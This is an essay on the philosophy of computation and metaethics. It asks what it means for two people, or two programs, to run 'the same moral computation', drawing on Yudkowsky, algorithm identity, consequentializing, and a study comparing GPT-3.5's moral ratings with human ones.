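# Criteria for counting two agents as running the same moral computation

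## What does it mean to say that people share a moral computation?

A moral computation is the abstract process that turns a person's picture of a situation into a moral verdict, such as "wrong" or "permitted". Some philosophers and some writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want) think that words like "right" and "should" refer to such a process. The unity claim is a bolder thesis, often paired with this view, that all or nearly all human beings run the same moral computation.

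If the unity claim is true, two people who disagree about abortion are answering the same question, and at least one of them is wrong. If it is false, they may be answering different questions, in which case both could be right. We can't test the claim, or say what would count against it, without a criterion of sameness, which is a rule for deciding when two people's computations are the same. There are several candidates, and they classify the same pairs of people differently.

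### A question its owner cannot print out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, developed his version of the view in a series of blog posts in the summer of 2008. He wanted to build an AI that would do what is right, so he needed an account of "right" that a machine could in principle compute. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he proposes replacing the word with what it stands for, which is an enormous list of questions about a situation, such as whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. The list also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them. People use this list every day but cannot write it all down, just as they cannot list their own neurons.

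A property that a brain computes can still be a matter of fact. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that automatically tags any group of objects with the remainder left when their number is divided by 5. To such a mind, 17 objects look "remainder-2-ish". The objects have no physical "2" label, yet anyone who reports a remainder of 3 is wrong. On his account, rightness is a far more complicated property of the same sort.

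Yudkowsky treats "right" as a function, a rule that pairs each input with one output, and its only input is the situation. He rejects a two-input version that takes a situation and a person, and judges the situation by whatever that person currently values. If someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people, the two-input version implies that killing becomes right once the drug takes hold. On the one-input reading, the drug changes what you do, but killing is still wrong, because the word "right", as you use it now, already names one particular computation.

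The philosopher Toby Ord tried to summarize Yudkowsky's view by saying that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), using two imaginary calculators to explain why. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first calculator works out what 2 + 3 is. The second works out what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so any number would be correct. Yudkowsky argues that people resemble the first calculator. They ask a definite question, about saving people, having fun and much else, rather than "What will I decide?", and they can get the answer wrong.

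Ord then asked what the definite question is. Suppose Mary now values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would lead her to value everybody's. Is her question about her own pleasure or everybody's? Yudkowsky replied that it includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to those arguments, and that "should" ordinarily refers to where the arguments would lead her. So a "fixed" computation still allows her to change her mind, because what is fixed is the starting point and a specification of how it may change. His view is therefore somewhat closer to Ord's summary than the example of the two calculators suggests.

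Philosophers use the term "idealization" for this kind of imagined correction, which means asking what a person would judge with full information, sound reasoning and time to reflect. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an online reference entry that restates Yudkowsky's theory, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think she would ask for it if she could see what you see. The entry lists three directions of correction: knowing more, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better. The third also includes more self-control, which raises the question of which part of the self does the controlling. Showing that the corrections lead to the same result in any order requires a further argument.

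### How Bob can be wrong about his own morality

Another philosopher, Richard Chappell, objected that the theory leaves no room for disagreement. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong. Chappell argued that, on Yudkowsky's account, Bob's statement is true if and only if his own norms prohibit abortion, so if they do, Sally has nothing left to dispute.

Yudkowsky answers in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) that Bob cannot directly see what his own norms prohibit. Chappell seemed to him to picture a flat list of opinions that included "abortion is wrong", whereas Yudkowsky meant a compact specification that generates opinions. A person can know every step of an algorithm without knowing its output. Yudkowsky's example is a Turing machine (an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with six internal states and two symbols. Its complete description fits on an index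 card, but it writes about 4.6 × 10<sup>1439</sup> ones before it halts.

Bob can go wrong in several ways. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of. He may be confused about consciousness, and so define "person" in a way he would later reject. He may think that God's commands settle the matter when no God exists. Or his religious upbringing may influence how he weighs the considerations, although he no longer regards that influence as legitimate.

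The upbringing case is awkward because somebody has to decide whether Bob's childhood interferes with his morality or is part of it. Yudkowsky relies on Bob's own view of which influences count, and mentions in passing that he and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about how far to trust Bob's account of his own morals.

### The damaged calculator

Yudkowsky uses arithmetic to explain how separate people can share a computation. Suppose someone tells you that a rectangle of pebbles measures 19 by 103. You can work out that there are 1957 pebbles without looking at them. Calculators of many different designs would also give 1957, and you can predict that they will agree before anyone presses a key if you know that they are all multiplying 19 by 103. The computation is what the calculators, the pebbles and your own thinking have in common.

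If a cosmic ray strikes one calculator and it shows 1959, every transistor in it still obeys the laws of physics, and no physical fact about the device marks 1959 as a mistake. Yudkowsky says that calling it a mistake means that the machine is no longer answering the question its user had in mind. He is also willing to say that the damaged machine now implements a different computation. The same device can therefore be described as a faulty multiplier or as a device that correctly computes something else.

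This hardly matters for calculators, because people built them to multiply and anybody can check their answers by counting pebbles. But no engineer designed the human brain to answer moral questions, and we have no similar way to check its answers.

Yudkowsky extends the analogy to people with an example about a bomb. Bob and Sally both consult an abstract procedure called Enamuh ("humane" spelled backwards). Bob concludes that its output is "cut the blue wire", and Sally concludes that it is "cut the brown wire". One of them may have misapplied the rules, as a child might make a mistake in long multiplication. One may have a false belief about how the bomb is wired. Or they may be using the name "Enamuh" for two different procedures, in which case both are wrong to think they are talking about the same thing. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

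If the two Enamuhs differ only in the sixth decimal place, too little to change which wire gets cut, Yudkowsky lets Bob and Sally ignore the difference. So, at least for an argument between two people, "the same computation" need not mean an identical one, only one close enough to give the same verdict on the question at hand.

*By Which It May Be Judged* (2012) makes the same distinction four years later, using the example of three people who find a pie at the same moment. Yancy thinks it is fair for each to get a third, while Zaire wants the whole pie. In more complicated cases, people may dispute what is "fair" because someone has made a mistake in working out what fairness requires, because someone has a false belief about the world (such as that there are two pies), or because they attach different functions to the word. In the last case, Yudkowsky writes, there is no disagreement, "just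 different people wanting different things".

### How much unity?

None of this shows that Bob and Sally, or any two people, run the same computation. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky comes close to assuming that they do when he tells the reader that the big function he is talking about happens to be the one that labels things as right in the reader's own brain. He limits the hope to "neurologically intact humans" and bases it partly on the evolutionary argument in his *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that complex adaptations need many genes working together and so must be nearly universal in a species.

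Some readers objected, including one who complained under *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that anyone who didn't fit, usually the psychopath, was classed as defective, which protects the unity claim by definition. Yudkowsky then partly conceded, writing that he did not assert that all humans end up in the same moral frame of reference under any particular method of idealization. He thought only that people usually underestimate how alike they are. He still advised against telling an opponent that the two of you are merely "different optimization processes". He reserved that remark for a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about the number of paperclips.

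One can therefore accept that the computation is fixed but doubt that people share it. The Arbital entry ties "right" to the result of idealizing each person at a single moment, which gives each person her own computation. We would then have to find out whether yours and mine coincide.

### Chappell's question

It is hard to establish whether two people share a moral computation. In the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Chappell asked Yudkowsky to say "exactly which empirical facts serve to define morality_Bob". In another exchange, he made the question more pointed by comparing two worlds. In the first, Bob and Sally mean different things by "Enamuh". In the second, they mean the same thing and one of them is miscalculating. Chappell asked which facts about Bob and Sally make it one world rather than the other.

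Bob and Sally's present behavior can't settle whether Bob is misapplying a morality they share or correctly applying a different one, because they might say and do exactly the same things in both cases. A complete map of their brains wouldn't settle it on its own either, because someone would still have to decide which brain processes belong to the computation and which are noise. Chappell suspected that the physical facts permit many such decisions. For example, Bob is misapplying the shared morality if the influence of his upbringing counts as noise, but correctly applying his own if that influence counts as part of the computation. The simplest reply to Chappell is that a person who miscalculates will accept correction.

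Without a definition of what it means to share a moral computation, evidence cannot count for or against the claim that people share one. A defender of the claim can attribute any disagreement, however persistent, to an error by one of the parties, while an opponent can attribute it to the parties running different moral computations.

### Ana and Ben

A small invented case helps to keep the options apart. Ana and Ben have each learned that a friend of theirs has stolen something, and each must decide whether to report it. Both work out a score,

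score = *a* × harm prevented − *b* × loyalty owed,

and both report the friend if the score is above zero.

| | *a* | *b* | Harm prevented (as believed) | Loyalty owed | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | report |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −4 | do not report |

The letters *a* and *b* are parameters, numbers that can differ between users of a procedure while its steps stay the same. Here they are the weights given to harm and loyalty. The structure is the rest of the formula, meaning which considerations enter and how they combine.

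Whether Ana and Ben run one function or two depends on whether *a* and *b* count as inputs. If they do, Ana and Ben run the same function on different numbers. If *a* and *b* are built into the function, there are two functions, because the same theft, with the same harm and the same loyalty, can produce "report" from one and "do not report" from the other. Commenters on Yudkowsky's posts encountered this problem in 2008 and later. One imagined a machine that makes as many copies as it can of whatever object someone hands it. Two such machines, one given a paperclip and the other a pencil, have the same code but no goal in common. Another commenter proposed calling two people's values "parametrically identical" when they share their source code but fill in a term such as "self" differently, as with two egoists who both follow the rule "benefit me". Yudkowsky's argument about the pill depends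 on building the values into the function, because if they were inputs, the pill would only supply new inputs to the same function.

So Ana and Ben have the same formula, the same figure for loyalty and the same cut-off at zero. They differ in their weights, in what they believe about the harm, and in what they end up doing. Which of these differences, if any, makes theirs two moralities? Each candidate criterion picks out something else to look at:

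- Two agents run the same moral computation if they would give the same verdict in every possible case, by whatever route (extensional sameness).
- They do so only if they also reach their verdicts by the same procedure (intensional sameness).
- They do so if the same considerations enter and combine in the same way, even where the weights differ.
- They do so if they respond to the same reasons, a reason being a feature of a situation that counts for or against an act in an agent's judgment.
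- They do so if they would agree after idealization, whatever they say now (convergence).

The table gives enough information to apply only some of these criteria. It does not record why Ben puts the harm at 2, whether he would revise that figure after talking to Ana, or whether anything she could tell him about the victim would change his weights.

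## When do two programs count as the same computation?

Extensional and intensional sameness apply to programs as well as to people, but programs are much easier to study because a programmer can read every line and run the program on any input. Nobody can do that with a person's conscience. If it is hard to say when two programs are the same, it will be at least as hard to say when two moralities are.

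Programs can put a list of names in alphabetical order in different ways. Mergesort and quicksort are two standard methods. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. Quicksort picks one name, moves the earlier names to its left and the later ones to its right, and then repeats this on each side. A much slower method tries every possible order until one is alphabetical. All three turn the same jumbled list into the same sorted list, so they compute the same function. But for 20 names, mergesort needs at most 69 comparisons, while the third method may have to try about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders.

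In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky (2010) distinguishes between functions, such as sorting; algorithms, which are methods of computing a function; and programs, which are pieces of code. If a professor teaches mergesort and asks the class to program it, students who don't copy each other will write many different programs that all implement the same algorithm.

Two programs are extensionally the same if they compute the same function, meaning they give the same output for every input. This criterion seems too coarse, since it counts mergesort and a program that sorts by trying every order as the same computation. Requiring the same code seems too fine, because adding a comment or a blank space would create a new computation. Requiring the same algorithm is stricter than the first criterion and looser than the second, and it is what "intensional sameness" usually means.

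The same distinctions apply to Ana's formula from the previous section, twice the harm minus the loyalty. She could double the harm and then subtract the loyalty, or subtract the loyalty from the harm and then add the harm again. Both routines always give the same verdicts, and few people would call the second a different morality. It is less clear whether two rival moral theories that give identical verdicts count as the same morality.

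### No general test for "same function"

Extensional sameness is precise, but nobody can check it in general, even with the complete code of both programs. This follows from a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

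No procedure can always tell whether two programs compute the same function. If such a checker existed, we could take any program P and input x and write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and returns 0 whatever its own input. This new program would compute the same function as "always return 0" if and only if P stops on x. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any program stops on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

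The theorem doesn't rule out proving that particular programs give the same outputs. Mathematicians can prove, for example, that mergesort and quicksort both sort. If two programs always stop and accept only a finite number of inputs, one can also compare their outputs one by one. This may be true of people, since they live for a limited time and can take in only so much detail. But the list of situations a person could judge is far too long to check, so anyone who claims that two people would agree in every possible case needs some knowledge of how they reach their verdicts.

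### Euclid by division and by subtraction

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than just compute the same function. He said the problem was probably "pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) agree in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, arguing that no precise relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

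One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. In the usual version, you divide the larger number by the smaller, keep the smaller number and the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is 0. With 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. In the other version, you only subtract, taking the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6.

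Most mathematicians call both the subtraction version and the division version Euclid's algorithm, though there are good reasons to call them different algorithms. Subtraction is slower, taking 999 steps for 1000 and 1 where one division would do. A child who has learned to subtract but not to divide can carry out only the subtraction version. Mathematicians usually present the division version, although Euclid described the one with subtraction. They also use the name for a variant that measures the distance to the nearest multiple. For 48 and 18, the multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, so this variant goes straight to 6 and skips the remainder of 12 that ordinary division gives.

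The answer can also depend on the level of description. A textbook would treat a version that divides and a version that subtracts repeatedly as two procedures. But on a very simple machine that represents numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to program division is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions may be the same program.

Blass and colleagues think that whether people judge two algorithms to be the same depends partly on their interests. The inventor of an algorithm is more likely than someone who later modifies it to say that the modified version is really the same. They think purpose matters more. An engineer programming a small device may treat two procedures as different because one needs much more memory, while an engineer with a large computer ignores the difference. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's method from numbers to polynomials cares about the idea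 behind it and hardly at all about its speed.

Even for one person with one purpose, it can be unclear where one algorithm ends and another begins. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, putting each stack in order by inspection, and then merging the stacks in pairs. Stacks of three to five papers are convenient, but any size would work. With one paper in each stack, the method is mergesort, and with all the papers in a single stack, it is insertion sort, which places each item in turn among those already in order. Raising the stack size by one hardly seems to produce a new algorithm, yet enough such increases turn mergesort into insertion sort, and everyone regards those two as different algorithms.

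Sameness has to be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Being "hardly different" is not transitive because small differences can add up, just as removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap of sand, even though no single removal seems to turn the heap into something else.

Negligible differences can add up, which is awkward for the unity claim. Yudkowsky let Bob and Sally ignore a difference in the sixth decimal place. That is sensible when two people are arguing about one wire, but it doesn't extend to a whole species. People could form a chain in which each person's moral computation differs negligibly from the next person's, while the people at the two ends disagree about a great deal. A defender of unity has to say how much any two people's computations can differ and still count as the same.

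In *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, Bergstra and Middelburg (2014) reply that disagreement about whether two programs express the same algorithm is weak evidence that no precise definition is possible, because people are bound to disagree until someone defines it. They offer a definition for simple programs that only set and read bits, jump forward and stop. Under this definition, for example, renumbering the places where a program stores intermediate results doesn't change the algorithm, and neither does swapping two instructions whose order never matters.

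Bergstra and Middelburg's relation is precise and transitive, but it is also strict. Programs that it classes together always take the same number of steps, so a rule of this kind would separate versions of Euclid's method that most mathematicians treat as the same. Bergstra and Middelburg say only that they capture the ordinary notion to a reasonable degree, and they are unsure how to treat a program with a superfluous instruction. We can evidently get a precise standard by choosing one, but the objection that ordinary usage doesn't single it out still stands.

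### Distance instead of sameness

Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, measures how far apart two programs are instead of classifying them as the same or different. The measure uses rewriting procedures that turn any program into one that computes the same function, for example by adding a comment. Each procedure has a complexity, roughly the length of the shortest code for it. A chain of these procedures can turn one program into another. The chain's complexity is that of its most complex procedure, however many procedures it contains, and the distance between the two programs is the lowest complexity of any chain connecting them.

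A thousand trivial edits therefore count for no more than one, but this does not by itself make all programs for a function close together. Suppose a program has two compartments and a switch that determines which of them runs. You could start with mergesort in the active compartment, type quicksort into the idle one letter by letter, and then flip the switch. Doubrovinski points out that the last step is not trivial. A procedure for flipping switches must never change what a program of this type computes, even if its compartments compute different functions, and no procedure can check in general whether two compartments compute the same function. The procedure would need built-in information about the particular programs it may switch, which makes it complex.

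The distances between programs that compute the same function have no upper limit. If they did, a finite set of rewriting procedures could turn any one program for a function into all the others. Applying those procedures in every combination would produce a list of all the programs that compute the function, which a stronger relative of Rice's theorem shows is impossible.

There is also no general method for calculating the distance between two programs, even roughly, and even when that distance is definite. For any function with infinitely many permissible inputs, no program can estimate the distances to within a fixed amount or a fixed factor, even with an oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a given program will stop.

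The measure does handle Blass's exam papers. Up to a constant, the distance between the ends of a chain of programs is never greater than the largest distance between neighbors, so if we call two programs the same whenever they lie within some chosen distance, sameness carries along the whole chain. But a fairly simple procedure could recognize the exam-sorting program and raise its stack size by one. With any threshold large enough for that change not to matter, the two ends of the chain would also count as the same. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and Doubrovinski leaves open whether this is the only reasonable way to measure distance.

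The measure is also of limited use for comparing moralities, because it covers only programs that compute the same function. Ana and Ben reach different verdicts from the same facts, so the measure doesn't define a distance between them.

### From programs to minds

The best-known version of these distinctions in psychology and linguistics comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that one can understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the level of representation and algorithm concerns how it does so, and the level of implementation concerns the physical parts that carry it out. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect, such as that the bill should not depend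 on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. Two registers can both add even if one works in decimal and the other in binary, or one has cogs and the other transistors.

Yudkowsky's calculators share a computation at Marr's top level, which concerns what function is computed. If he means that level for morality too, the unity claim requires only that people reach the same verdicts from the same inputs, and they could do so by quite different routes.

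The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted a model of the mind to do more than match a person's outputs. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), he called a model weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm. Timing can help distinguish the two. For example, a person who finds greatest common divisors by repeated subtraction needs one step for 1000 and 500, but 999 steps for 1000 and 1. A person who divides needs one step for each pair.

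Such evidence depends on knowing what counts as one step. The person who divides may do so by subtracting very quickly. Pylyshyn argued that every mind has a functional architecture, a fixed set of basic operations from which it builds everything else, and that algorithms are the same only if they are the same in terms of these operations. By his test, an operation isn't basic if a person's beliefs or goals can change how it works. The architecture would fix the level of description, and so settle the question that Blass and colleagues left to the observer's purposes. This solution is attractive, but psychologists have no agreed list of basic operations for moral judgment.

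Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction in linguistics. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986) he contrasted "E-language", which treats a language as a set of sentences or utterances outside the speaker, with "I-language", the procedure inside the speaker that produces and interprets them. Suppose two speakers accept all the same strings of words, including "old men and women", but one always groups that phrase so that only the men are old, and the other so that everyone is. They have different I-languages. Chomsky thought that linguistics should study the internal procedure. He also took it to belong to an individual, so that "English" is only a loose name for many similar procedures.

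The philosopher W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that when two sets of grammatical rules yield exactly the same sentences, it is unclear what it means to say that a speaker follows one and not the other. Chomsky regarded this as the usual situation in science, where the evidence never rules out all theories but one, and where new kinds of evidence may help. He assumed that there is a fact about which set of rules is in the speaker's head.

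### Does a brain perform one computation?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle doubted whether even the complete physical facts determine what a system computes. In 1988 Putnam considered a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an abstract machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is always changing slightly, so it is never in the same physical condition twice. If "A" stands for all the conditions it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" for all the others, then the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would. Searle similarly maintained that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

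Putnam accepted that a rock cannot implement a machine that must take particular inputs and give particular outputs. But he argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every procedure that would connect them. If so, two people who always gave the same verdicts would share all their procedures, and intensional sameness would add nothing to extensional sameness.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam matched the rock with only one run of the machine. An object implements a machine only if it would also have made the right transitions from other starting states and with other inputs. Putnam's mapping does not guarantee that the rock would have done so if, for example, the sun had come out at 12:03.

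Chalmers found that this condition alone is too weak. One of his machines prints 0 whatever number it receives. Another tests whether the number is prime, then prints 0 in either case. If the first machine is fitted with a dial and a complete record of its inputs, its states can be grouped so that it counts as testing for primes. He therefore requires the parts of a computation to correspond to separate physical parts that affect one another as the computation specifies. The only false implementations that still meet this requirement are astronomically large systems, and he admits that he has no complete account of what is wrong with them.

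This rules out the rock, but a smaller problem remains. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can carry a low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) or high (above 5) voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. What the gate computes depends on which voltages we count as 0 and which as 1.

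| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes "and" on one reading, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and "or" on the other, because one input of 1 is enough. Both readings meet Chalmers's conditions, and Shagrir argues that such gates can make up very complex systems with two equally good descriptions. Suppose Bob's brain contained such a gate, with one input for harm and one for betrayal. We could say that he condemns an act only if it is both harmful and disloyal, or that he condemns it if it is either.

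Chalmers had already accepted that one physical system can implement several computations. He holds that each description is objectively true or false of the system, and that our purposes decide which of the true ones we use. This is enough for his aim of showing that rocks don't have minds, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which morality is Bob's.

In 2024 Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a stricter criterion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes. If several physical states stand for one computational state, knowing which of them the system is in must not tell us anything more about the course of the computation. A rock warming in the sun fails because we could tell from its exact temperature how far the supposed computation has got. Shagrir's gate seems to pass under both readings. When only a high voltage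 counts as 1, it makes no difference to the answer whether a 0 is a low or a middle voltage. On the other reading, it makes no difference whether a 1 is a middle or a high voltage.

Another response is to look at what the gate is connected to. If an arm moves whenever the output reaches a middle voltage, "or" seems the natural description. Shagrir concludes from such cases that which computation a system performs sometimes depends on content, meaning what the system's states represent. The philosopher Frances Egan treats content as a gloss that theorists add to a computation. She notes in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that on Shagrir's view the description of the computation would then be partly a gloss too. In the moral case, an appeal to content may also assume the answer. To say which moral computation Bob performs, we would first have to know whether a state in his brain represents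 wrongness or merely something he dislikes.

Piccinini's mechanistic account relies on function instead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing certain states according to certain rules. A machine that breaks down during a computation has therefore computed incorrectly, because its parts have not performed their function. If computing is only a matter of causes and effects, the machine has simply computed something else, as Yudkowsky was willing to say of his damaged calculator.

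Biologists usually define the function of an organ, such as the brain, by what it contributes to survival and reproduction, since no designer specified one. By that standard, Bob's moral judgment malfunctions when it stops serving those ends, but Sally means something different when she tells him he is wrong about abortion.

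## Is it enough that two agents give the same verdicts?

Extensional sameness, the simplest criterion, requires only that two agents' verdicts match in every possible case. A third person, Cara, illustrates what this criterion can miss. She works with Ana, who reports a thief whenever twice the harm exceeds the loyalty she owes. When Cara learns of a theft, she looks it up on a company list that marks each kind of theft "report" or "ignore". The list doesn't mention loyalty, and it marks "report" for every kind of theft whose harm is 2 or more on Ana's scale.

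Cara and Ana have so far agreed in every case. Every thief has been a friend to whom each owed loyalty of 3, and Ana's score, 2 × harm − 3, is above zero when the harm is 2 or more and below zero when it is 1 or less. If the thief were instead a brother, with a loyalty of 6 and a harm of 2, Ana's score would be −2. She would keep quiet about her brother, but Cara would report hers.

We would not have learned this from a thousand more thefts by friends. Even a varied record would leave many possibilities open. If 30 kinds of case can arise and 20 have done so, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways Cara could judge the other ten, and only one matches Ana's verdicts on all ten. As with programs, only knowledge of how Cara decides could justify expecting that match, and the criterion excludes such knowledge.

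Suppose the company extends its list until it matches Ana's verdict in every case, brothers included. Cara and Ana would then pass the test. But if the company later decided that investigations cost too much and changed some entries to "ignore", Cara's verdicts would change and Ana's wouldn't.

A defender of the criterion could say that a theft at a company with a different list is one more case in which the two disagree. But the list seems to be part of how Cara judges situations, not part of the situation. Yudkowsky's pill raises the same problem. If everything that could change a person's verdict counted as part of the situation, a blow to the head would count too, and probably no two people would ever match.

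### Rewriting a theory to keep its verdicts

Moral philosophers have long debated whether theories that give the same verdicts are the same theory. The debate concerns consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, ranks outcomes by total happiness. Critics object that it would require a judge to convict an innocent man to prevent a riot. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, describes the usual reply, which is that a consequentialist can count the violation of the man's rights as part of what makes an outcome bad, and so agree with the critics about the judge.

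James Dreier named this move "consequentializing" in 1993. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore explains that you do it by taking whatever a theory uses to decide which acts are right and using it to rank outcomes instead. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Consequentializing*, applies this to the theory that acts are right when they accord with God's will, as set out in the Ten Commandments. The rewritten theory ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above those in which she breaks one. The same lies and murders are wrong under both versions. This works only if an outcome includes the act itself, so that one result of lying is that you have lied.

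To account for promises, consequentializers also have to give each person a separate ranking of outcomes. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, although two broken promises seem worse than one. Marius Baumann's book chapter *Going Algorithmic* explains why it doesn't help to give Abe's promise extra weight in a shared ranking. Bert would then have to break his own promises whenever that allowed Abe to keep his, which also conflicts with common sense. With separate rankings, Abe's can count it as worse for Abe to break his promise than for Bert and Carl to break theirs, while Bert's gives special weight to Bert's promises.

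In its general form, the procedure ranks the outcome of every act a theory permits above the outcomes of the alternatives it forbids. If such a ranking exists, the verdicts must match.

Brown argues that some moral theories give verdicts that no consequentialist theory can match. He takes consequentialism to require a single ranking of outcomes that holds for every person and every choice, and he proves that a theory's verdicts fit such a ranking only if they meet three conditions. They must not depend on who is choosing. They must always leave at least one permissible option. And if they ever permit option A while forbidding option B, they must never permit B when A is available.

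The last condition excludes theories that require only a good enough outcome. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option that yields at least 80% of the well-being of the best one available.

| Option | Well-being | Choice among A, B and C | Choice among A, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | right | right |
| B | 80 | wrong | right |
| C | 120 | right | – |
| D | 60 | – | wrong |

When C is available, the cut-off is 96, so A is right and B is wrong, and a ranking would have to put A above B. When D replaces C, the cut-off falls to 80 and both A and B are right, so the ranking would have to put them level. No single ranking can put A both above B and level with it.

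Brown's conditions have met resistance. Dreier thinks theories that sometimes leave no permissible option are implausible, while Jussi Suikkanen's *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* (2020) describes at least five ways to rewrite such theories. Giving Abe and Bert separate rankings seems to get around the requirement that verdicts not depend on who is choosing, but Brown replies that this leaves too many rankings. Nobody ever has to choose between an outcome as ranked for Abe and one as ranked for Bert, so those comparisons can be rearranged without changing any verdict, and no single ranking is *the* good that everybody should maximize.

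Brown welcomes these limits, because a consequentialism that could absorb every rival would have no content. But his result doesn't show that verdicts are hard to copy. Benjamin Sachs pointed out in 2010 that a list of dos and don'ts, with one entry for each case ("DON'T kill Jones"), can reproduce the verdicts of any consequentialist theory. Such a list is much like Cara's completed list. *Going Algorithmic* denies that it is a theory, because it doesn't explain why any act is right.

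### One theory or two?

When the rewriting does succeed, Dreier (*In Defense of Consequentializing*, 2011) regards the original and the new version as one theory in two notations, much as 100 °C and 212 °F are one temperature. Suppose one person says equality helps to make an act right but doesn't make its outcome good, and another says equality helps to make the act right by making its outcome good. Dreier thinks they would soon see they differ only over a label. He suspects we have no idea of a good outcome apart from the idea of what we ought to choose.

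Portmore disagrees because moral theories also explain their verdicts. A utilitarian, a follower of Kant and a contractualist (who bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject) might all conclude that the right acts are exactly those that maximize happiness, but still disagree about why.

Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), shows that Dreier's and Portmore's arguments are incompatible, although people often treat the two as allies because both favor rewriting. Portmore recommends the rewritten theory as more attractive than the original, which makes no sense if, as Dreier holds, they are the same theory. Schroeder also doubts that "good" is just a label. He cites a theory, imagined by Robert Nozick, on which we should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice one human being for others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one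 being's gain can offset another's loss, whereas the ban divides acts into permitted and forbidden. This difference gives someone who holds the theory a reason to call happiness good and to describe the ban as something else.

In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people agree that we should always maximize happiness, one because God wills it and the other because happiness is what makes outcomes good. If the believer became convinced that God wants us to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that torturing them is right, but the other person would not. Dreier could answer that he equates only theories that agree in every possible world, and that if God is necessarily good, these two theories do. But the believer could still change her mind about God, just as Cara's company could change its list. Dreier's answer may be good enough for theories,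 which are fixed, but it is less convincing for people, because how they would revise their verdicts seems to be part of their morality. Yudkowsky thought so too when he included Mary's responsiveness to arguments in what she means by "should".

### Language models and human raters

Researchers have compared people with large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, by checking how closely their verdicts match. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues drew on five published papers for moral scenarios ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. They showed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the human ratings for 16 scenarios and asked it to rate another 464 from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would mean the two sets rise and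 fall together perfectly.

Dillion and colleagues called the finding "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on obvious features, such as an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse on cases where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

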